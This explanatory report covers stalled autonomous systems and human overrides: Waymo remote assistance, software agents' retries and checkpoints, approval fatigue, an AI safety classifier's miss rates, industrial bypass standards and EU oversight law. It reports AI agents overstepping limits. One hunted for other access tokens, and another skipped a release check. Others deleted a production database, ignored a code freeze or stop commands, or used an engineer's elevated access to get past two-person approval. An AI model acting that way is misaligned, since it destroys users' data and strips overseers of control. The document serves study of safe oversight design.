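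Waymo would not tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it had per helper, or when it would have more capacity to respond. Without its helpers' reply times, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay came from too few helpers, slow answers, or streets that were already jammed.

### What regulators have asked for

The first federal questions concerned school buses. NHTSA, which can seek recalls of unsafe vehicles, opened an evaluation on 17 October 2025. By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Koopman.

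After the power cut, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety, accountability and responsiveness. A filing by Waymo shows that the California Public Utilities Commission asked, among other things, what remote support passengers can use when they need to get out of a car. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants federal rules to require backup capacity for remote operations.

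San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo to work with local agencies on emergency plans and better communication. In Washington, Senator Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026 and wrote to NHTSA. He also announced plans for a bill covering helpers' location and qualifications, connection delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). According to his report, no federal standard sets an acceptable delay for remote assistance.

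In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, called a *recall query*, into 2,895 Waymo cars. It is examining whether the 2025 software fix worked, because most of the reported school-bus incidents happened after the fix. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that period and a citation requires somebody to record the violation.

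Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the incidents after the fix. The cause matters for remote assistance because the software update could not have corrected a helper's wrong "No". The NTSB may answer that question for the Austin case, but Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would arrive around the start of 2027 at the earliest. The NTSB's recommendations will not be binding.

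## Stalled software agents and the people who approve their next step

People nearby can see a stopped robotaxi. When a software agent stalls, its operator may see only a line of text, while the half-finished work is in a bank's computer or a remote database.

Such an agent has two main parts. A language model, trained to generate text, proposes the next action, such as a command or a request to a payment service. The software around the model, called the *harness*, carries out the action and returns the result to the model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, count retries, checkpoints, approval requests and recovery procedures as parts of the harness. Two products that use the same model can have different harnesses, so the same "Continue" button can have different effects in each.

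### What "Continue" does

If a tool fails or takes too long to respond, "Continue" may repeat the same call, or it may pass the error to the model and let it try something else. Repeating the call is easier for an operator to predict. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which its coding agent, Claude Code, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

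Skipping a failed step can also be dangerous. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) asked experimental agents to change the type of a rented cloud computer, which meant saving a copy, destroying the original and building a new one from the copy. Three of the four agents had to manage these steps themselves, and their failures came when they tried to save the copy. An operator who told such an agent to skip that step would be telling it to destroy the computer with no copy to rebuild it from.

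Retrying doesn't fix a missing permission. Telling the agent to "continue" works only if somebody grants the permission first, and the agent may then keep it long after the step that needed it. Agents sometimes look for a way round the refusal. In one example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent's login failed partway through a task, and the agent began searching settings files for other access tokens, which work like passwords. In another, a check failed before a software release, and the agent bypassed it on its own by repeating the command with an option that skipped the check.

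An agent can also repeat itself until it reaches a limit. Yang and colleagues had one agent click through a cloud provider's web pages to set up three computers on a shared network. It kept failing until it had used all 100 of its permitted steps. Another 100 steps would probably have gone the same way, since nothing had changed. Errors on the web pages were harder to interpret than those given to agents that typed commands, which got precise error codes and logs and sometimes corrected their own mistakes. The models are old, so the failure rates are out of date, but an agent still needs new information to escape a loop.

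The fourth kind of stall can occur without a malfunction. The harness halts before a sensitive action, which goes ahead if the operator approves it. If the operator chooses "don't ask again", later actions also go ahead without the operator seeing them first.

### A payment that may have gone through

An agent has ten bills to pay. It pays six and sends the seventh payment, and then the connection drops. The agent reports the same timeout whether the request never reached the bank or the bank paid and its reply got lost.

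When an agent stalls because a payment to a supplier timed out, forcing a retry pays the supplier twice if the first payment went through, and skipping the payment leaves the bill unpaid if it didn't. Suppose the bank has already paid in 40% of such timeouts, recovering a double payment costs €50 in staff time, and an unpaid bill brings a €40 late fee. Retrying then loses €20 on average (40% of €50), and skipping loses €24 (60% of €40). If the bank had paid in half of all timeouts, skipping would be better, because it would lose €20 and retrying would lose €25. The operator can't tell from the timeout message which of these two rates is closer to the truth.

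A status query checks whether the payment exists at the bank. Out of 100 timeouts, the bank has paid in 40. If the query finds 36 of these payments and misses four that the bank is still processing, an operator who retries only when the query finds nothing will pay four bills twice. The average loss falls to €2, and waiting a few minutes before running the query would reduce it further.

A unique request identifier makes a retry harmless. The harness attaches the identifier to the payment request, and if the bank receives the same identifier again, it returns the original result without paying a second time. This works only if the retry carries the same identifier and the bank still has it on record. A language model that rewrites the request may generate a new identifier, and the bank will then treat the retry as a new payment. The harness should therefore create and save the identifier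 before sending the first request.

A saved checkpoint matters most when the whole run has to restart. Without one, the agent starts again at the first bill, pays six suppliers twice and may pay the seventh twice too. If the agent saved a checkpoint after each completed payment, it resumes at the seventh bill. The checkpoint won't show whether the bank paid that bill, because the connection dropped before the agent had a result to save.

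| Protection | What the operator does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Restarts the whole run | €320 |
| None | Skips the seventh bill | €24 |
| None | Retries the seventh bill | €20 |
| Checkpoint | Restarts the run, which resumes by retrying the seventh bill | €20 |
| Status query | Retries only if the query finds no payment | €2 |
| Unique identifier | Retries with the same identifier | Close to zero |

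Approvals can be duplicated, just as payments can. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes a control system for companies' AI agents that ties each approval to one exact action and lets the agent use it only once. Its tests include replaying a request whose response was lost, and they record "unknown" as a separate outcome. "Unknown" is a better status for the seventh bill than "failed", which could prompt a retry. The tests follow fixed scripts, so they don't show how often real agents run into this problem.

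Rolling an agent back to an earlier checkpoint restores its records but doesn't reverse its effects on the outside world. If the checkpoint predates a payment to a supplier, the agent loses its record of having paid, and recovering the money still requires the supplier's cooperation. Nor can a rollback make people forget an email or a published password they have read. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking system and then couldn't restore the person's place. Another agent, asked to clear one project's temporary files, deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Wang and colleagues observe that an action can be undone only if it preserved what is needed to reverse it.

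According to Zhu and Cai, the evidence that agents can recover safely is much weaker than the evidence that they can act in more places, partly because researchers often test recovery in environments they can reset.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, suffered one of the best-known agent failures when a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the failure to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and a company called Railway hosted the data. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives a detailed account by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who wrote it within two days, while he was angry with both suppliers.

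The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which is meant for testing, when it hit a fault, a mismatch in login credentials. It could have stopped and reported this. Instead, according to Crane, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion command. The volume belonged to the live system, and its data was gone nine seconds later, apparently along with the backups.

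The agent went past the fault by itself, without anyone pressing "Continue", and Railway agrees that nobody had told it to delete a database. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so we can't tell whether a person approved the deletion carelessly or never saw a prompt. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Agents' explanations of their own actions are unreliable, but this one is consistent with the rest of the story.

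Three protections could each have limited the damage. The first was a narrower token. PocketOS had created its token to manage web addresses, but the token had authority over the whole account. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the company hadn't made the right choice obvious. The second was a delay. Railway held deletions made on its website for 48 hours but immediately carried out those made through its API, the interface that other programs use. The third was a separate backup. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed all recent backups. Abdelwahab writes that it only made them look unavailable and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

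Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that Railway recovered the data. Until then, PocketOS had to run on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours, but after more than 30 hours Crane was still waiting to hear whether the data could be recovered.

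Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had made much the same mistake. In the support thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, the customer explains that a database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached in the same place. Trying to clear the fault, the customer deleted the wrong one through the API. A Railway employee replied in a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made on the website.

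The two cases suggest that the missing delay before deletion becomes permanent mattered more than the agent's poor reasoning. In one case an agent deleted the wrong volume while trying to clear a fault, and in the other the customer says they made the same mistake themselves. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would also be recoverable for 48 hours. This delay works regardless of who sends the command or what they believe about the volume.

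### Lack of control, lack of time and failed handover

Wang and colleagues classify the PocketOS deletion under "no timely intervention", one of their three categories for cases where people could not stop an agent. The categories can overlap, and the counts depend on which incidents became public.

In 81 of the 695 incidents, the problem was lack of control, meaning the user had no easy way to pause, redirect or limit the agent. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. He gave that order through the same channel as every other instruction, and the agent could fail to follow it. A token without permission to delete would have blocked the deletion even if the agent ignored the freeze.

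Sixty incidents fall under lack of time, 54 of them involving highly autonomous agents. In these cases, the failure becomes visible too late for anyone to prevent its effect. Even a perfect stop button would hardly have helped Crane, who would have had nine seconds to notice the command, understand it and react. In another case, an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records without pausing for approval, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left.

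In the 42 cases of failed intervention or handover, somebody recognises the problem and tries to step in but doesn't restore control. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

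A stop command that always works would have saved most of those emails but would not have helped PocketOS. A 48-hour delay would have helped in both cases, but it suits deletions better than payments due today.

Wang and colleagues list several ways in which requiring approval before risky steps can fail to solve these three problems. An agent can skip the approval step, or the step can be missing for the one operation that matters. The agent can also inherit the approver's authority. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took on an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An approver who is present may also stop checking what they approve.

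### How often people approve

Most of the 2026 figures on approvals come from Anthropic, which sells the agent studied, Claude Code, and benefits if customers can leave it running. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, found that the median turn (one stretch of work by the agent) lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from just under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

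According to The Decoder's summary of the study, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These trends are compatible because users who don't approve each action beforehand have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad one. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

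Anthropic also looked at tool calls by other companies' agents that use its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Latent Space. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would make about eight that appear irreversible.

When Claude Code does ask for permission, users nearly always give it. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% when it introduced an automatic alternative, and 97% in August 2026. As with the hospital alerts, a high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

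### When software answers instead

Anthropic's alternative, *auto mode*, passes risky-looking actions to a second AI model, which allows or blocks them. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent has to look for a safer approach. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. If no user is present, the program ends.

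Anthropic compared auto mode with people by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught just six that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

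The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even near the start, they approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, and fatigue within the session can't explain most of those misses. The testers were working on somebody else's code and risked nothing by approving, so people guarding their own data may do better.

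Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using another AI model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did.

The automatic check also misses risky actions. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it let 17% through, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the check missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these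 were missed because the check doesn't examine ordinary file edits.

On 10,000 routine actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions it would block 83 dangerous ones and about 400 safe ones, so only about one block in six would be correct. If the agent can try another route, most false blocks lead to one extra attempt and don't need anyone's attention. As with the warehouse robot's repeated stops, three blocks in a row are a reason for more suspicion, unless they share a cause.

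Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and in October 2026 it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Whether approving wears out the approver

That advice assumes people can still review such changes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that they may not be able to, because overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

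Mitchell and colleagues argue that to approve a step well, a person has to judge it as an expert would, remember the agent's plan and earlier actions, and anticipate side effects. People acquire and maintain these abilities by doing the work, which the agent now does. Approvers also answer a long series of routine requests, which encourages quick, habitual responses, and people don't easily switch to slow analysis when an unusual request appears. Mitchell and colleagues also see a risk of a feedback loop, in which developers train agents on what users accept and careless approvals teach the agents to behave in ways a careful user would have refused.

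In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. More directly relevant research found that experienced developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some said they felt distant from the code they had to review.

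The evidence that people lose attention is stronger than the evidence that they lose skill. Writing an essay differs from approving a deletion, and reports of feeling distant don't measure ability. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, which is too short for expertise to fade. The higher interruption rate among experienced users also doesn't fit a simple decline in skill, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether those interruptions were good. A convincing test would follow the same people for months and measure how well they do the work unaided.

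The usual reply is that fewer, better-chosen requests would preserve attention for the decisions that matter. In *Aegis OS* (2026), the agent works on an isolated copy of the files and asks for approval once, before its changes reach the real ones. This cut the number of requests by 94%, to one per task, in 50 scripted tasks with 1,500 actions in total. No one reviewed the requests, and the paper's calculation assumed that each would take five seconds. That is very little time, because each approval covers about 30 actions.

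In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people evidently do think about some requests. But a user who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong design might still miss a dangerous command inside it. In Ting Yan's study of a simulated assistant, answering fewer requests did not lead people to block more of its excessive actions. Anthropic's testers also missed most of the dangerous commands, even though they had not had much time to tire.

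Approval requests probably need to be clearer about consequences as well as better chosen. A prompt that showed a volume's long identification code and asked whether to delete it would have helped Crane little. A prompt stating that the volume held live customer data, and that deleting it would also delete the backups, would have given him a reason to refuse.

Cutting the number of requests also does nothing to maintain reviewers' skills, and could make their decline worse. Someone who sees one request a week can give it plenty of attention but gets little practice, and in a system like auto mode, the request may arrive only after the software has failed to find a safe route. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the reply, because they want interruptions at well-chosen points. They also ask employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and have them keep up the skills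 that the agent would otherwise replace.

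## Engineering and legal rules for a safe override

Long before AI agents existed, process plants and factories had to set rules for when people may override a safety stop. These rules permit some overrides, but only once other protection is in place.

### Bypassing a trip in a process plant

A refinery or chemical plant usually has a safety system separate from its ordinary controls. If the pressure in a vessel gets too high, the safety system closes valves or stops pumps, which engineers call a *trip*. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, lets a plant bypass part of one because technicians may have to test or repair a sensor while the process is running.

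Under the standard, somebody with the authority has to approve the bypass. The plant may keep running only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. For example, an operator might watch a second pressure gauge and stand ready to shut the plant down by hand. Operators have to know how long the bypass may last, the control room has to show that the bypass is active, and a log has to record it.

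The time limit matters because the chance of an accident grows the longer the bypass stays on. Suppose the pressure reaches a dangerous level at random, once in ten years on average. The chance that it does so during an eight-hour bypass is about 1 in 11,000. If everyone forgets the bypass and it stays on for a year, the chance is about 1 in 10. A display and a log make people less likely to forget it.

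That calculation works for a planned repair, when nothing suggests that the pressure is high. It fails if an operator bypasses the sensor because it has just tripped the plant, since the trip is evidence of danger. The standard's conditions still make sense then, but the substitute protection may have to handle a real emergency immediately.

### Why workers defeat machine guards

ISO 14119 covers interlocks, the switches that stop a machine when somebody opens its guard. Under the standard, designers should work out why a worker might want to defeat an interlock, then remove that motive where they can. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, writes that European machinery law also requires manufacturers to prevent tampering and the incentives for it.

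German accident insurers have tried to measure how common bypassing is. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, explain that accident studies pointed to frequent, deliberate bypassing, but nobody had reliable figures or knew the motives. The project began in September 2003, according to DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance association. The researchers received 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies, and insurance advisers filled in a more detailed form about individual bypasses they found on site.

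KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that workers had defeated around 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently. The problem was also widespread on newer machines. Workers often had no safe way to set up a machine, adjust it or find a fault. Some machines required a bypass before maintenance could begin, according to DGUV (2006). British research on computer-controlled machine tools also identified poor design as a cause, and *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* reports that workers often found the guards impractical.

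DGUV recruited 839 people for a newer German survey, which ran from late 2019 to summer 2022. It sought workplace safety experts through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media advertising. According to EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), the survey found that people tamper with more than a quarter of all machines, that this causes about 10,000 injuries a year, and that managers mostly tolerate it. The injury figure comes from the survey, not from a count of investigated accidents.

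The fall from 37% to about a quarter doesn't show an improvement, because the older figure is a share of protective devices and the newer one is a share of machines. If 100 machines have four guards each and workers defeat one guard on 26 of them, they have tampered with 26% of the machines but only 6.5% of the guards. People who answer an advertisement for a survey about tampering may also have seen more of it than most.

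Both surveys are still a good reason to treat frequent bypassing as a sign of a design problem. If workers can adjust a machine only with the guard open, designers could add a slow mode that runs while the worker holds down a button. A similar design problem may explain why so many Claude Code users had at some point switched off or relaxed its permission checks. Hiding that setting would make it harder to use, but users would have just as much reason to look for it.

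### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include some AI used in education and the justice system. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it. The overseer must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

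The halt must leave the system "in a safe state". A car that stopped on a railway line would not meet this requirement, even if its stop button worked.

The Act covers forcing a system onward less clearly. It counts decisions among an AI system's outputs, so a robot's decision to halt might be an output that a person may override. But Article 14 exists to prevent or reduce risks, and it doesn't specify what a person should know before overriding a halt, who should approve the override or how long the override may last. Its closest rule covers identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

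None of this applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The Annex III rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them.

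The same law took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Article 14 will therefore not directly bind the maker of a warehouse robot whose AI detects people in the aisle. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that workers can die if such a system fails. EUROGIP notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, not abolish them. Whether the change weakens protection depends on rules that the Commission has yet to write.

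Many software agents will also fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that updates an online shop probably isn't high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, they find that the Act does not clearly require the organisation using the system to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. The provider must build in or specify those measures, and the organisation must appoint competent overseers and suspend use when serious risks appear.

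Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that stop switches and rollbacks will work well for agents. Designers of an automatic switch have to foresee the events that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. The first problem is less serious for a button that a person presses, since the person can react to something nobody foresaw, but a rollback needs a safe state no matter who starts it.

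### Interruptibility and intervenability

In the Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make interruptibility one of ten principles. It requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. Developers should therefore build the controls outside the agent's own reasoning. A stop command sent as a chat message doesn't meet this standard, and one Meta director's agent kept deleting her emails after she sent such commands.

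Under this principle, an operator could slow an agent down, pause it, isolate it or finally shut it down, depending on how serious the problem is. Bengio and colleagues also say that whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs should be responsible for reversing what it did there when necessary.

The principle does not require a control that forces an agent past a fault. The nearest provisions concern starting again. One framework described in the companion report lets an agent stop, ask a person, or retry with a revised plan. The report also finds that major platforms share an approach in which a paused agent resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. This account describes company practice and official guidance, and Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence behind their ten principles varies considerably in maturity.

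Herrmann's "Intervenability" proposal comes closer to forced continuation. In one example, software warns a plant operator that a pump will soon fail. She deliberately ignores the warning to learn how reliable it is, with a spare pump ready to limit the damage if the first one fails. She could also raise the pressure threshold for a while, after checking whether the new setting would have caught earlier failures, so that she knows how much protection she is giving up.

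An intervention of this kind ends by itself, like the timed button for truck brake assistants, whereas IEC 61511 relies on people to remove a bypass on time. The automatic return needs care, because a check that comes back on during a delicate step could itself cause a stall. Herrmann knows of isolated examples, such as a heating system's party button, but of no complete interface built this way. Testing one would be hard, because it is meant for rare problems that nobody can reproduce on demand.

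All these rules and proposals deal with stopping a system, but only IEC 61511 sets detailed conditions for keeping one running without a safety function. Those conditions are meant mostly for planned work. The designer of an AI agent has to piece together rules for the "Continue" button from several fields.

### A release stalled at the fifth server

Suppose an agent is installing a new version of an online shop on ten servers, one at a time. After updating each server, it runs a health check, a test request that the server should answer. When all ten are done, it will delete a part of the order database that only the old version uses. The first four servers pass, but the fifth doesn't answer in time, so the agent halts with the message "Deployment error. Continue?"

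A brief network problem could have caused the stop, which would make it a false alarm. Or the new version may crash on that server, in which case sending customers there would lose orders. The other nine servers are working, so the operator can wait an hour or two. Eight conditions would make an override safer here, though some are much better supported than others.

Retry, bypass and takeover need separate controls. The operator should see "Repeat the health check", "Go on without the check" and "Take over the release" instead of a single "Continue". This recommendation rests mostly on reasoning, plus one accident. The AirAsia captain had seen circuit breakers clear the same warning as the approved buttons, but in flight the breakers did far more than the buttons. Some products already separate these choices. Bengio and colleagues describe an Amazon service that distinguishes approving an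 agent's action from taking back control to change the action's details. Whether separate buttons lead to better decisions remains untested.

Designers should also classify faults by the worst harm that continuing could cause. Repeating the health check harms nobody, so the operator can do it freely. Skipping the check could lose orders, so it should need a second engineer's approval. Deleting part of the database could destroy records for every customer, so the agent should offer no bypass for a fault at that step. A trial and a case support this approach indirectly, though neither compared a graded scheme with an ungraded one. In the trial, the Philadelphia drug alert roughly halved reorders but delayed four treatments, which is a reason to keep the strictest blocks for the most serious dangers. In the case, regulators responded to the Therac-25 accidents by insisting on a full suspension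 for every fault related to the dose.

Repeats need a limit, after which the agent calls someone with more expertise. Two repeats of the health check would be a reasonable start, though this number comes from the warehouse calculation and rests on reasoning alone. Claude Code's auto mode has a comparable limit. The count should be tied to the fault so that restarting the agent doesn't reset it. This kind of limit suits the health check, which only requests information, but reinstalling the software could do damage on the first attempt.

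### What the operator should see

The operator also needs evidence from a source that the fault cannot corrupt. The agent's log and the shop's monitoring screen may both depend on the network that has just failed. Suppose the payment company's own records show which server requested each payment. If the old servers took about 50 payments each in the past hour and the four updated ones about 49, the new version seems to work, though the fifth server could still have a problem of its own. If the updated servers took only 20 each, a problem that repeated health checks would not have revealed, the operator should return them to the old version and leave the fifth for later.

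The support for using independent evidence comes from individual cases, such as the working intercom in the second Tyler accident and the browser cart that contradicted an agent's log. Bengio and colleagues also recommend monitoring that runs independently of the agent and doesn't rely on its reports, though this is guidance rather than a trial result.

If the agent can't tell whether the fifth server has the new version, the screen should show "unknown", for the same reason as with the unconfirmed payment. This recommendation rests mainly on reasoning, and the false "no dose" reading at Hamilton is an example of the danger. The experiment that made an agent write "OK" or "FAILED" did not test "unknown" as a third choice.

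An "unknown" is more useful if it comes with a way to resolve it. Here the operator could check the hosting company's system to see which version the fifth server is running. A saved checkpoint would confirm that the first four are finished, and a request identifier would let the agent retry the fifth installation without the risk of performing it twice.

### What should hold if the operator is wrong

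An independent barrier has the best support of the eight conditions. The evidence is one comparison between cases, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, and one standard, IEC 61511, which requires substitute protection.

For the release, the barrier could be the router that distributes customers among the servers. It would send only a few customers to the fifth server at first and move them to the other servers if their payments failed. The agent must not have permission to change the router's settings.

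Suppose a faulty fifth server would cost €6,000 in lost orders before anybody noticed, and waiting for a specialist costs €300. Going on without the check is worthwhile only if the chance of a true stop is below 5%. If the router limits the loss to €600, the threshold rises to 50%. With a 14% chance of a true stop, the operator can therefore go on if the router limits the loss but should otherwise wait, even though the operator knows the same amount about the server in both cases.

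The company also needs enough trained staff for its worst hour, as the case of San Francisco's stranded robotaxis shows. If the service that runs the health checks breaks down, every release in the company may stall within minutes. With 30 stalled releases, two engineers and ten minutes for each decision, the last team gets its answer after two and a half hours. European law requires competent overseers for high-risk systems but doesn't specify how many. If the 30 stalls share a cause, one engineer could decide for all of them at once, but a wrong decision would then affect all 30. It would be safer to let one release go ahead, watch it for a few minutes and then let the others follow.

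Finally, a log should lead to a repair. Each entry should record the fault, what the operator saw, who made the decision and when any bypass ends. If the same timeout occurs three times in a month, that should trigger a repair job that stays open until somebody finds the cause, even if a test passes right after a restart.

IEC 61511 supports keeping an override log, and the AirAsia 8501 crash supports linking that log to repairs, because successful resets there hid a worsening fault. Herrmann similarly proposes that frequent interventions of the same kind should prompt a permanent change to the system. Operators will hide their overrides if managers use the log mainly to assign blame. The German finding that managers mostly tolerate defeated guards points to a different failure, in which nobody repairs a problem that everybody knows about.

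### When there is no time for conditions

Rules like these can slow people down in an emergency. For Lufthansa 2904, waiting was the main danger. If the new version of the shop were losing every customer's order, looking for a second engineer could do more harm than a wrong decision.

Most of the conditions take no time during an emergency because the separate buttons, fault classes and router are already in place. Looking for independent evidence and calling a more senior person do take time, but a company can prepare for both. It could decide in advance that if more than half of all payments fail for two minutes, the engineer on duty may return every customer to the old version without asking anyone. The payment company's records would provide the evidence.

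Apollo 11 is the best example of this kind of preparation, because a failed rehearsal had led to the list of alarms that the controllers relied on. One success doesn't prove that rehearsals work in general. But in a drill, a team can discover with little at stake that the engineer on duty lacks a password, or that switching to the old version takes 20 minutes instead of two.

Preparation helps only in emergencies that somebody foresaw and that the operator recognises in time. The Warsaw crew had only seconds to recognise theirs. Operators can also start using the fast route routinely if they learn that calling something an emergency avoids the second approval. A review after every use would discourage this without delaying the override.

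Herrmann wants intervention controls to be as quick to reach as an emergency stop. That is right for pausing the release or returning customers to a version that worked an hour ago. Quick access is riskier when the control lets someone continue without a check, and the Philadelphia hospitals deliberately chose an inconvenient method for that. An advance authorisation to force a system onward should therefore name the check the operator may skip and the barrier that must still be working. If the router is down too, the authorisation should lapse and the engineer should have to call someone.
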